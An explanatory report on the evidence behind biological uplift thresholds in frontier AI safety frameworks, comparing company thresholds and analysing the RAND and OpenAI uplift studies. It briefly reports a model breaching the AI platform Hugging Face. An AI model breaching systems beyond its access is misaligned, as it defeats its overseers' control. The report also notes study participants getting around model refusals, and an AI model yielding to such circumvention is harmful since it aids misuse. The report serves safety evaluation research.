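# The evidence behind biological uplift thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

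## What a biological uplift threshold says and what evidence it needs

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and which protections it will add when a model has such abilities. The evaluation organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing a framework was at first voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to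 defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached.

Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a developer's description of something a model might be able to do, with a promise about what the developer will do once a model can do it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the company's rewritten policy, calls these "if-then" commitments and gives an example from biology: if a model has biological skills that could help someone create a dangerous weapon, then the company brings in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will not release a model at its "High" level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections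 whatever its competitors do. These protections include access controls, security measures and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

A biological uplift threshold applies this scheme to biological weapons. Uplift means how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The threshold is the level of uplift towards a weapon at which the developer must assess further or strengthen its protections. Developers could instead have based thresholds on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Another option was a level of risk, such as a yearly probability of mass casualties. That is closer to what people worry about, but it is very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,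 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

### Six thresholds and their later versions

The Forum found that its members had adopted slightly different versions of one threshold, which is crossed when a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Such people are the "novices" in this debate, though each company draws the boundary differently. In May 2025 the six thresholds had the following parts (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; STEM for science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

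| Developer | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "material uplift" through expert-level, interactive instruction | other publicly available research or tools | reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | people with "basic STEM backgrounds", funding and up to a year | "significantly assist" | online resources of 2023 | obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
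| Google DeepMind | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" with dual-use protocols | not stated | a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Meta | small cells of "low or moderate skill actors" | "sufficient" scientific and operational capabilities | publicly available research or tools | success at complex chemical and biological workflows; consistent laboratory work |
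| Microsoft (High) | "a medium-skilled actor", e.g. with a STEM education | "meaningful uplift" | not stated | developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| Microsoft (Critical) | "a low-skilled actor" | "significantly lowers the barriers" | not stated | developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI (High) | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | creating known biological or chemical threats |

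Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, the threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons and no longer names a baseline year. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to create or obtain and deploy such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The reference page *CB Threat Models* gives this wording under the label CB-1, now the threshold's usual name.

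Google DeepMind has also changed its wording. METR quotes the September 2025 version, in which the company looks for uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, Google DeepMind added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level". Google DeepMind (2025) says, in a post it later updated, that this level applies in certain domains.

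OpenAI's April 2025 wording was apparently still in force in early September 2026, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, repeats the cybersecurity thresholds from that version. However, OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In December 2025, METR quoted the same thresholds for Meta and Microsoft that the Forum had listed in May, and still described Amazon's threshold in terms of a model that guides malicious actors towards CBRN weapons.

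Several companies have a further threshold for models that help people who are already experts. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's counterpart is CB-2. Under wording introduced in May 2026, it covers a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit for a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

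### What the shared words leave open

The six companies agree that novices matter but define them differently. Someone with a biology degree and no laboratory career is a novice for OpenAI and Anthropic. For Microsoft the same person is "medium-skilled", and a "low-skilled" actor has less training. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be a professor of physics. Google DeepMind sorts people by resources instead of training, so a virologist with no money might count as low-resourced. These definitions determine whom a researcher has to recruit. An experiment that gives undergraduates one afternoon with a model doesn't test the person in Anthropic's earlier text, who has money and a year to work.

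A threshold also needs a baseline, which is what people may use if they don't have the model. The baseline can be updated over time or fixed at a past year. If it is updated, a new model is compared with everything freely available today, including last year's models. Each generation might then add only a little to the one before, and no single model would ever cross the threshold, even though the total help available to a novice grew a great deal. The Forum gives this as the reason for fixing a year, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, though they chose different years. It also acknowledges that as the surrounding world changes, a comparison with 2021 or 2023 becomes a worse measure of what one more model adds, and it treats the right choice of baseline as an open question.

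No company gives a number for how much help counts as "significant". OpenAI describes its High thresholds as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which replaces one vague word with another. It does define severe harm in figures, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them, a ten-thousandfold difference. The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement here, and that this makes comparisons between companies difficult.

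The thresholds also differ in how far they extend toward actual harm. Meta's two scenarios stop at laboratory competence, which a researcher could in principle observe directly using harmless materials. OpenAI's threshold extends to creating a threat, and Amazon's and Anthropic's extend to deploying one. Google DeepMind's later version extends to expected harm (harm weighted by its probability), which an experiment cannot measure without estimates of how many people would try to cause harm and how far they would get.

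Even with good advice, a person needs materials, equipment and a place to work to make a working weapon. The Forum therefore warns that informational uplift alone may not be enough, and recommends using its consensus threshold mainly to trigger more assessment or more safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly says that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

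### Why the line is there, and whether a model has crossed it

A biological uplift threshold raises two separate questions that are easily confused: why developers set it where they did, and whether a given model has crossed it. Someone could answer either question well without being able to answer the other.

The case for drawing a line at help for novices is an argument about the world, and it goes roughly like this:

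1. Some people without specialist training would use a biological weapon if they could make one.
2. What stops them is, to a large extent, lack of expertise.
3. An AI model could supply enough of that expertise to change the outcome.
4. The resulting attacks would be severe, and more frequent than they would otherwise be.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable, there is a plausible causal path from it to severe harm, the outcome is "net new" compared with what existing tools allow, and nobody could undo the harm in time. It associates the High level with a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents, and the Critical level with greater severity, possibly millions of deaths. The High threshold, which concerns help to novices, is therefore largely a claim about the number of attackers. The evidence for it would be histories of past attempts, studies of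 where untrained people get stuck without AI, and estimates of how many more would succeed if expertise were no longer scarce. If the main obstacle turned out to be materials or laboratory access, a model could give excellent advice and change little, and the threshold would be in the wrong place however well anyone measured the model.

The most direct evidence of whether a model has crossed the threshold comes from an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Suppose 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. Half may use only the internet, and 5 of those 100 succeed. The other 100 also have a model, and 10 succeed. The uplift ratio is 10 divided by 5, or 2, and the absolute gain is five percentage points. If 40 and 45 had succeeded instead, the gain would still be five points, but the ratio would be about 1.1. Neither figure settles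 whether the help is "significant" in the frameworks' sense, which concerns danger. That sense differs from statistical significance, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large.

Small studies often miss real effects. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. If the model in the invented case truly doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a study with 100 people in each group would have at best about a one in four chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance would require more than 400 people in each group. The observed ratio of 2 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 0.7 to 5.6, so the model could slightly lower people's chance of success or make them five times as likely to succeed.

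Such experiments are slow and expensive, so developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, given to models and sometimes to people. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology laboratory work. A company can quickly run a benchmark on each new model. But a benchmark score measures what the model knows, while uplift also depends on whether a novice asks the right question, recognises a wrong answer and can carry out the advice. Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help, has a similar limit because experts know what to ask.

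The last of those steps, carrying out the advice, draws on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from a mentor. An example is a sense of when a routine procedure is going wrong. Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge a model can convey in words. A written exam can't replace a test in a wet lab, a physical laboratory where people handle biological materials. A wet-lab trial is an uplift study in which participants do the work by hand.

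There is no set method for combining all this evidence into a verdict. The Forum advises developers to rely on several evaluations, because a single one is unlikely to be decisive, and says it remains unclear which combination would be enough. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Proposals continue to appear, including *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026). In practice, the company that built the model usually decides whether it has passed. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

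The evidence needed also depends on where the burden of proof lies. A developer might add safeguards only after evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, or it might add them unless it can exclude that possibility, which is a rule-out decision. OpenAI reasoned similarly in the *ChatGPT agent* system card, where it applied High safeguards without "definitive evidence". The same study can support opposite actions under the two policies. If the invented trial had shown no significant difference, a developer waiting for proof would have gone ahead without extra safeguards. But a developer that had to rule out a doubling would have learned very little, because a trial of that size would probably have missed it.

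## What the frameworks cite and when they were written

The six companies' frameworks mostly do not cite a common set of experiments. We would expect such citations if the companies had taken their thresholds from the same experiments.

### The citation record

The first biological threshold appeared in the policy that Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September 2023. The threshold applied to any model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", and Anthropic chose biological weapons as the first area to work on. The only biological evidence it linked to was its own red-teaming. Anthropic judged that its model Claude 2 sometimes gave dangerous information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk by much. It also saw a real risk that the next generation of models would cross the threshold. The red-teaming helped Anthropic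 estimate how close Claude 2 was to the threshold, but was not evidence for setting the threshold at any particular level of help.

The same policy has a second, much more specific threshold for models that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic listed five sample tasks and set the threshold at passing half of the tasks, with a pass defined as at least one success in ten tries. It gave no tasks or figure for biology. Instead, it described first establishing who might attack and how, then working out which abilities would raise the danger past an acceptable point, and then designing tests for those abilities. It had not yet published any of this work, and it acknowledged "disagreements about every layer", including which threats mattered and how large an increase in risk was meaningful.

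OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, sets out four risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and gives a reason for each. A model reached the High level if it would enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create such a threat, or if it would enable an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. It reasoned that such help would be "a major increase in accessibility", especially for biological and chemical weapons, because their material requirements are less demanding. OpenAI cited no study to support this claim about what holds attackers back. It called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them as research came in.

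In the April 2025 version, OpenAI again cites no uplift study for the biological threshold. It lists "relevant publications from external researchers" among the things that had given it more clarity over the past year, but names none. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the threshold as "Tier 2" and adds an illustration. In it, the model would provide information like that from direct contact with an expert, hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. OpenAI cites no study for this description either.

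METR quotes passages on how the other four companies set their thresholds. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Meta starts with scenarios that could end in catastrophe and asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" them. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the understanding of frontier risks is still developing, and Amazon looks for abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety. None of these passages cites an experiment as the basis for a threshold, but they are short extracts, and the full documents may cite one.

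A developer could tie a threshold to data much more closely. METR has published a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier that defines its weapons threshold by scores on two benchmarks about laboratory protocols. The company fills in the scores, and a model must stay below all of them. As a guide, METR lists results on one of the benchmarks: 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for its older GPT-4o. Anyone can see which scores would cross such a threshold, but it describes a test result rather than how much a model would help an attacker. Among the published frameworks, METR finds that those of xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

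### What the Forum's consensus rests on

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum based its claim of an "emerging consensus" on the similarity between its members' thresholds and on a series of discussions with participants from universities, industry and government. Its member firms took part in those discussions, so some of the people who endorsed the threshold presumably worked for companies that had already adopted it, and the two grounds are therefore not independent. The Forum doesn't identify the participants or report where they disagreed, so readers can't check how the experts reached their judgement. Expert judgement may well still be the best available guide where a direct experiment would be dangerous or illegal.

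A footnote to the sentence that defines the threshold cites three publications "for similar discussions". Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) is a conceptual paper with no experiments. It distinguishes language models, which could make existing know-how available to more people, from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data and could increase the harm that skilled people can cause. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, is a policy article in *Science* that argues governments should have advanced biological models evaluated and, where necessary, require safety measures. It also presents no new data, and it is mainly about models trained on biological data, whereas the threshold concerns help to novices, most obviously from general-purpose chatbots.

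The third publication, a 2024 report by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, does contain data. It describes an experiment in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model. According to *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI's write-up of a similar experiment, the RAND team concluded that language models did not at that time increase access to information. So the only experiment behind the Forum's definition found no uplift, and the footnote offers no experimental support for the idea that novices gain significantly from a model. This doesn't count against the threshold, which is meant for more capable models than those RAND tested.

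### Which came first

The first uplift studies, the RAND report and OpenAI's experiment, appeared in January 2024. Two companies already had biological thresholds by then.

| Date | Document | People concerned | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, first policy | mainly attackers without a state behind them | search engines and textbooks |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first framework | anyone with basic training in a relevant field | existing resources such as textbooks and search engines |
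| January 2024 | RAND, experiment | teams in a planning exercise | the internet of the day |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI, experiment | 50 biology experts and 50 students | the internet of the day |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, second policy | people with basic STEM backgrounds | online resources of 2023 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, second framework | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | tools of 2021 |

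Anthropic's policy came four months before either result, so neither result can have produced its threshold. OpenAI's case is slightly less clear. Only six weeks separate its framework from its experiment, which is little time to recruit and vet 100 people, run supervised sessions of up to five hours and have experts grade the answers. Some of that work had probably begun before the framework came out, and the people drafting the threshold may have known about it. However, OpenAI describes the experiment as "following" the framework, to develop methods for evaluating the risk.

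OpenAI lists several earlier works, including the system card for GPT-4, which had shown that experts could get a model to share information relevant to biological threats. OpenAI adds that this left open whether a model gave people better access to such information than the internet did, and that the RAND study was "the only datapoint" on that question. When the first two thresholds appeared in 2023, then, the published evidence was that models held some dangerous knowledge, but whether people did better with a model than without one was still a guess.

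The thresholds also influenced the experiments. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic was already considering "controlled experiments" in which people with skills like those of real attackers would work with or without a model. OpenAI recruited students who had taken at least one university course in biology, which closely matches the person described in its December threshold. In August 2026, writing about a model that might have reached its highest cybersecurity level, OpenAI said it had published the framework "well before models approached" such a level in biology or its other risk areas. It had wanted a guide for noticing progress and planning a response, which requires writing thresholds before the data are available.

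There are signs that the studies affected later wording and tests. OpenAI's experiment divided the path to a weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, with one task for each. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI describes its current biological evaluations with the same five stages. The wording of the threshold also changed, from "meaningfully improved assistance" in 2023 to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in 2025, where "counterfactual" means compared with what would have happened without the model. That comparison was one of the experiment's design principles, and the write-up used the same word for it. OpenAI doesn't say that the experiment led to the change, so this is only a plausible guess.

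The dates don't rule out that the two studies influenced the remaining four companies. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed in February 2025, all late enough for anyone drafting a threshold to have read both studies. Anthropic's shift from attackers without state backing to people with basic STEM backgrounds also came after January 2024, but it came after OpenAI's first framework too, which already referred to such people.

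### A baseline that moved after the studies

In both experiments, the comparison group used the internet as it was at the time, which suited the 2023 thresholds well. Anthropic compared models with "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks, and said a model's classification might later fall if dangerous information became more widely available. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because otherwise each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to everyone else's. OpenAI's first framework also used textbooks and search engines as its baseline.

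The mismatch arose later, when Anthropic fixed its baseline at the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI fixed its own at the tools of 2021. Uplift over the 2021 baseline includes both what the model adds to today's internet and what today's internet adds to the tools of 2021. An experiment with a present-day comparison group measures only the first.

Suppose that out of 100 novices, 5 would succeed at some task with the tools available in 2021, 12 with today's internet, and 15 with today's internet and a new model. An experiment run today would compare 15 with 12 and find a gain of three percentage points, or a ratio of 1.25. Measured against 2021, the gain is ten points and the ratio is 3. Using the experiment's figure to answer OpenAI's question would therefore greatly underestimate the uplift.

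As long as the internet has become more useful to novices since the threshold's baseline year, an experiment run today gives a minimum for the uplift over that year. A clearly positive result therefore counts towards crossing the threshold. A result near zero is not very informative, because the comparison group may already have most of the improvement. The difference between a present-day baseline and the earlier one was probably small in the experiments of January 2024. OpenAI describes its comparison group as using databases, articles, search engines and what they already knew, all of which people had in 2021. The difference could be large in later experiments, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and even a group without a chatbot gets some help from AI unless the researchers block it.

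The bias runs the other way for Amazon and Meta, whose thresholds compare a model with publicly available research or tools. If those tools include other companies' free chatbots, an experiment that bars its comparison group from using any AI will overstate the uplift. The same trial could therefore understate a model's uplift by OpenAI's standard and overstate it by Amazon's. The direction of the error is less clear for Anthropic's 2023 baseline. People could already use GPT-4 and Claude 2 that year, but it is unclear from the threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, whether "2023-level online resources" include them.

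Researchers can't fully recreate 2021. They could limit the comparison group to archived web pages and old software, but participants would still know what they had learned since then. Forbidding all AI tools is the nearest practical substitute. It is also close to Google DeepMind's later baseline, which METR reports as "without generative AI".

The Frontier Model Forum's reason for using a fixed year still holds. But in the invented case, seven of the ten points come from changes that would remain even if the company never released its model. The other three matter to a company deciding whether to release, and a present-day experiment is the right way to measure them. OpenAI uses the fixed year for its threshold but considers present conditions when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements,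 provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says publicly that it is doing so, and that its safeguards stay stricter than the other developer's.

### Shared studies or a shared threat model

The documents suggest that the companies set their thresholds at similar points more because they shared a threat model, meaning an account of who might attack, how, and what stands in their way, than because they relied on the same studies. METR finds that threat models inform the capability thresholds, and that help with biological weapons is among the most common threat models. The procedures it quotes from Google DeepMind and Meta both start from ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2023, and Anthropic intended to settle its threat models before it designed any tests.

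Sandbrink's paper may have influenced both OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. It dates from June 2023, before any of the thresholds, and distinguishes between wider access and greater harm. OpenAI's first High level makes a similar distinction between a student who can now make a known weapon and an expert who can make a new one. OpenAI cites Sandbrink for a very similar distinction in its January 2024 write-up. Anthropic's first threshold also mentions both spreading existing capabilities and enabling new methods of attack. However, neither company cites the paper in its definition of the threshold, and other writers were making similar points at the time.

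The frameworks mostly credit one another. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, now called METR, for advice on its first policy. OpenAI acknowledged such policies in its first framework, and said in 2025 that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. These credits concern the frameworks' general design more than the biological threshold, but they show that the drafters read each other's work, which makes it hard to treat the six similar thresholds as separate judgements.

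The missing references don't prove that evidence played no part in setting the thresholds. A framework is a company policy, not a scientific paper, and its drafters may have relied on studies, private briefings or unpublished tests that they didn't mention. Anthropic said it was holding back its first work on biological threats, and some of what governments know about weapons is secret. But if unpublished evidence did determine the thresholds, nobody outside the companies can tell whether all six used the same evidence, or whether it was any good.

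The case for shared studies is stronger for testing. OpenAI reused the five stages of its experiment in its later evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test for several of the same steps, including acquiring materials and releasing a weapon. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI lists wet-lab studies among the "deep dives" it may use to check whether its quicker automated tests are right about a threshold. In this role, experiments help determine whether a particular model has crossed an existing threshold.

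The evidence has not yet helped establish how much uplift OpenAI's biological threshold requires. After its 2024 experiment, OpenAI called for research into what size of effect would be meaningful, but fifteen months later it left "meaningful" in the threshold without a number. The events around OpenAI's current rewrite of the framework did not involve biology. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the rewrite together with changes to its safety practices that followed a warning about one model's hacking abilities and another model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

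## Experiments on attack planning and written tasks

In an MIT class in 2023, three small groups of people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested candidate viruses and ways to obtain materials and outside help. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that once scientists had credibly identified viruses that could cause a pandemic, language models would put them within reach of people with little or no laboratory training.

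This conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise could support. No group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary search engine, which the students could also use. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledge that chatbots couldn't yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. RAND and OpenAI cite the exercise in their January 2024 studies, which included a comparison group without chatbots.

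### Teams with and without a model

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND had teams of researchers play attackers and write complete attack plans. Three teams, or "cells", worked on each of four scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Each cell had three members, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. In each scenario, RAND randomly gave one cell the internet alone and the other two the internet plus one of two models from the summer of 2023, which the report calls A and B. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

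Eight judges, four assessing the biology and four the operation, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored the plans again. RAND combined each plan's biology and operation scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. An attack needs both workable biology and a workable operation, so this method gives a lower score to a plan that is weak in either. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.

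| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight plans written with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four written without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. When RAND analysed the two models separately, neither model's plans scored significantly differently from those written with the internet alone. No plan came near a score of 7, where the "satisfactory" range begins.

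The table also shows why such a small study could detect only a large effect. The four internet-only plans differ by up to 1.3 points even though none of those cells had a model, so their average is a rough guide to what such teams can do. The standard error of the difference between the two averages (its typical error from chance) works out at about 0.46 points. With so few cells, a difference has to be about 2.2 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. That is roughly one point, the same figure Mouton and colleagues give. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.25 to +0.8, so the results are compatible with the model making plans much worse or improving them by most of a point.

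RAND's study could not reliably detect even a one-point effect. If a model truly added one point, a study like this would find a significant difference only about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for an 80% chance of finding one. Adding more cells with models would hardly have helped, because only four cells were internet-only. Even with a thousand model cells, a difference would have to exceed 0.9 points to be significant. RAND estimates that it would have needed ten times as many cells to detect a difference of 0.22 points, but the published scores suggest at least sixteen times as many, or about 200 cells.

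Differences between the people in the cells also made the comparison less reliable. Mouton and colleagues write that these differences "likely represent a much greater source of variability than access to an LLM". In scenario 4, for example, the internet-only cell spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario, and the plan scored lowest of the four in the comparison group. Without scenario 4, the plans written with a model would have averaged more than half a point below the internet-only plans.

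RAND gave scenario 3 to three further cells, all of which had a model. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen. These six people were the closest in the study to the novices in the developers' thresholds, but no similar team worked with the internet alone, so their low scores can't show whether the model helped them. The third cell consisted of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest of all fifteen, at 5.24. According to RAND, the biology in that plan came mainly from careful reading of published research. Only four judges scored it, and they skipped the discussion round that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

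RAND's study shows that two models with their safeguards in place gave the teams no large advantage in planning attacks. The chat logs do not support RAND's broader conclusion that attack planning was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could assist with. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells using it went back to ordinary searches. Model B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. A biological uplift threshold concerns what a model is capable of, and a model may be capable of answering questions that it refuses.

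### Individuals with and without GPT-4

OpenAI's experiment, published the same month, avoided some of these problems. Its 50 experts and 50 students worked alone, and OpenAI randomly split each set into 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The five written tasks took 20 to 30 minutes each on average. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a complete route to a weapon.

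Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. The expert graders didn't know who had used a model. They scored accuracy from 1 to 10, based on whether an answer included all the key steps. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones that depended on it. The graders scored completeness separately, based on whether the answer included the necessary details.

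GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but OpenAI warns that this may partly reflect language models' tendency to write long, detailed answers. A person searching the internet may find a detail and not write it down. OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time, and the answers were not noticeably more innovative.

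The experts' larger gain may reflect their expertise, the version of the model they used, or both. The students with GPT-4 had the ordinary version, unlike the experts. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. This matters for the thresholds because the students' result is closer to a measure of help for a novice, but it came from a model that refused some requests.

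OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift" and called it inconclusive. None of the differences passed OpenAI's test of statistical significance, and with 25 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. To gauge roughly whether the gains were large enough to matter, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either.

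### The dispute over the significance test

OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of five tasks, five outcome measures and two groups of participants, for a total of 50 tests. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three significant results on average. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If it counted all 50, the level for each test would be 0.1%.

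Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect in a small study. With 25 people in each group and no correction, OpenAI had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary). With a correction for 50 tests, the effect would have to be well over one standard deviation for the same chance of detection.

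Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and so understated the risk. OpenAI had corrected for multiple comparisons, which Marcus considers appropriate when researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. He argued that OpenAI had one main question, whether people answer more accurately with a model, and could have answered it with a single test of total accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this test would have given a significant result.

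The footnote doesn't specify a group, but it presumably refers to the experts, whose gain was much larger. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement, so a significant result means that the 90% confidence interval lies above zero. If the footnote does refer to the experts, the interval for their gain of 0.88 would lie between zero and about 1.8 points. The students' gain of 0.25 could pass the same test only if their average scores varied very little, with a standard deviation of about half a point or less.

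Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He points out that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses would all land heads only once in 32 attempts. But the tasks are not independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 experts did all five. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more capable people, its scores would be higher on every task. He also singles out a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, at least four of those five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. And the correction is meant to guard against picking out one striking task from ten comparisons after seeing the results.

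OpenAI had already conceded part of the general point in its write-up, saying that standard significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but that in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. Marcus has the better case on the main question. A single test of total accuracy is the natural choice for a study of whether a model makes people more accurate, and on that test the experts probably did gain something. The students' data are compatible with either no gain or a modest one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judged neither the RAND nor the OpenAI study conclusive and saw their main value in shaping future research.

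Later in 2024, before releasing its model o1-preview, OpenAI found that it helped trained experts plan an attack significantly more than Google search did, which had not been true of GPT-4o and older models. OpenAI still maintained that o1-preview couldn't meaningfully help novices. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence objected that OpenAI's test results didn't clearly establish this.

### Alarm levels and what scores can reach

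Meta ran an uplift trial with Llama 3, and Anthropic ran one with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Both trials were text-based, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's trial concerned plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Unlike the 2024 studies, it had a numerical alarm level, a "total uplift" of five times the internet-only result, which Anthropic would treat as a sign of significant additional risk.

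The internet-only result was 25%, and Ho and Berg noticed that this makes the alarm level hard to understand. If a perfect plan scores 100%, the largest possible uplift from that baseline is fourfold. An alarm set at five times the baseline can go off only if the baseline is 20% or lower.

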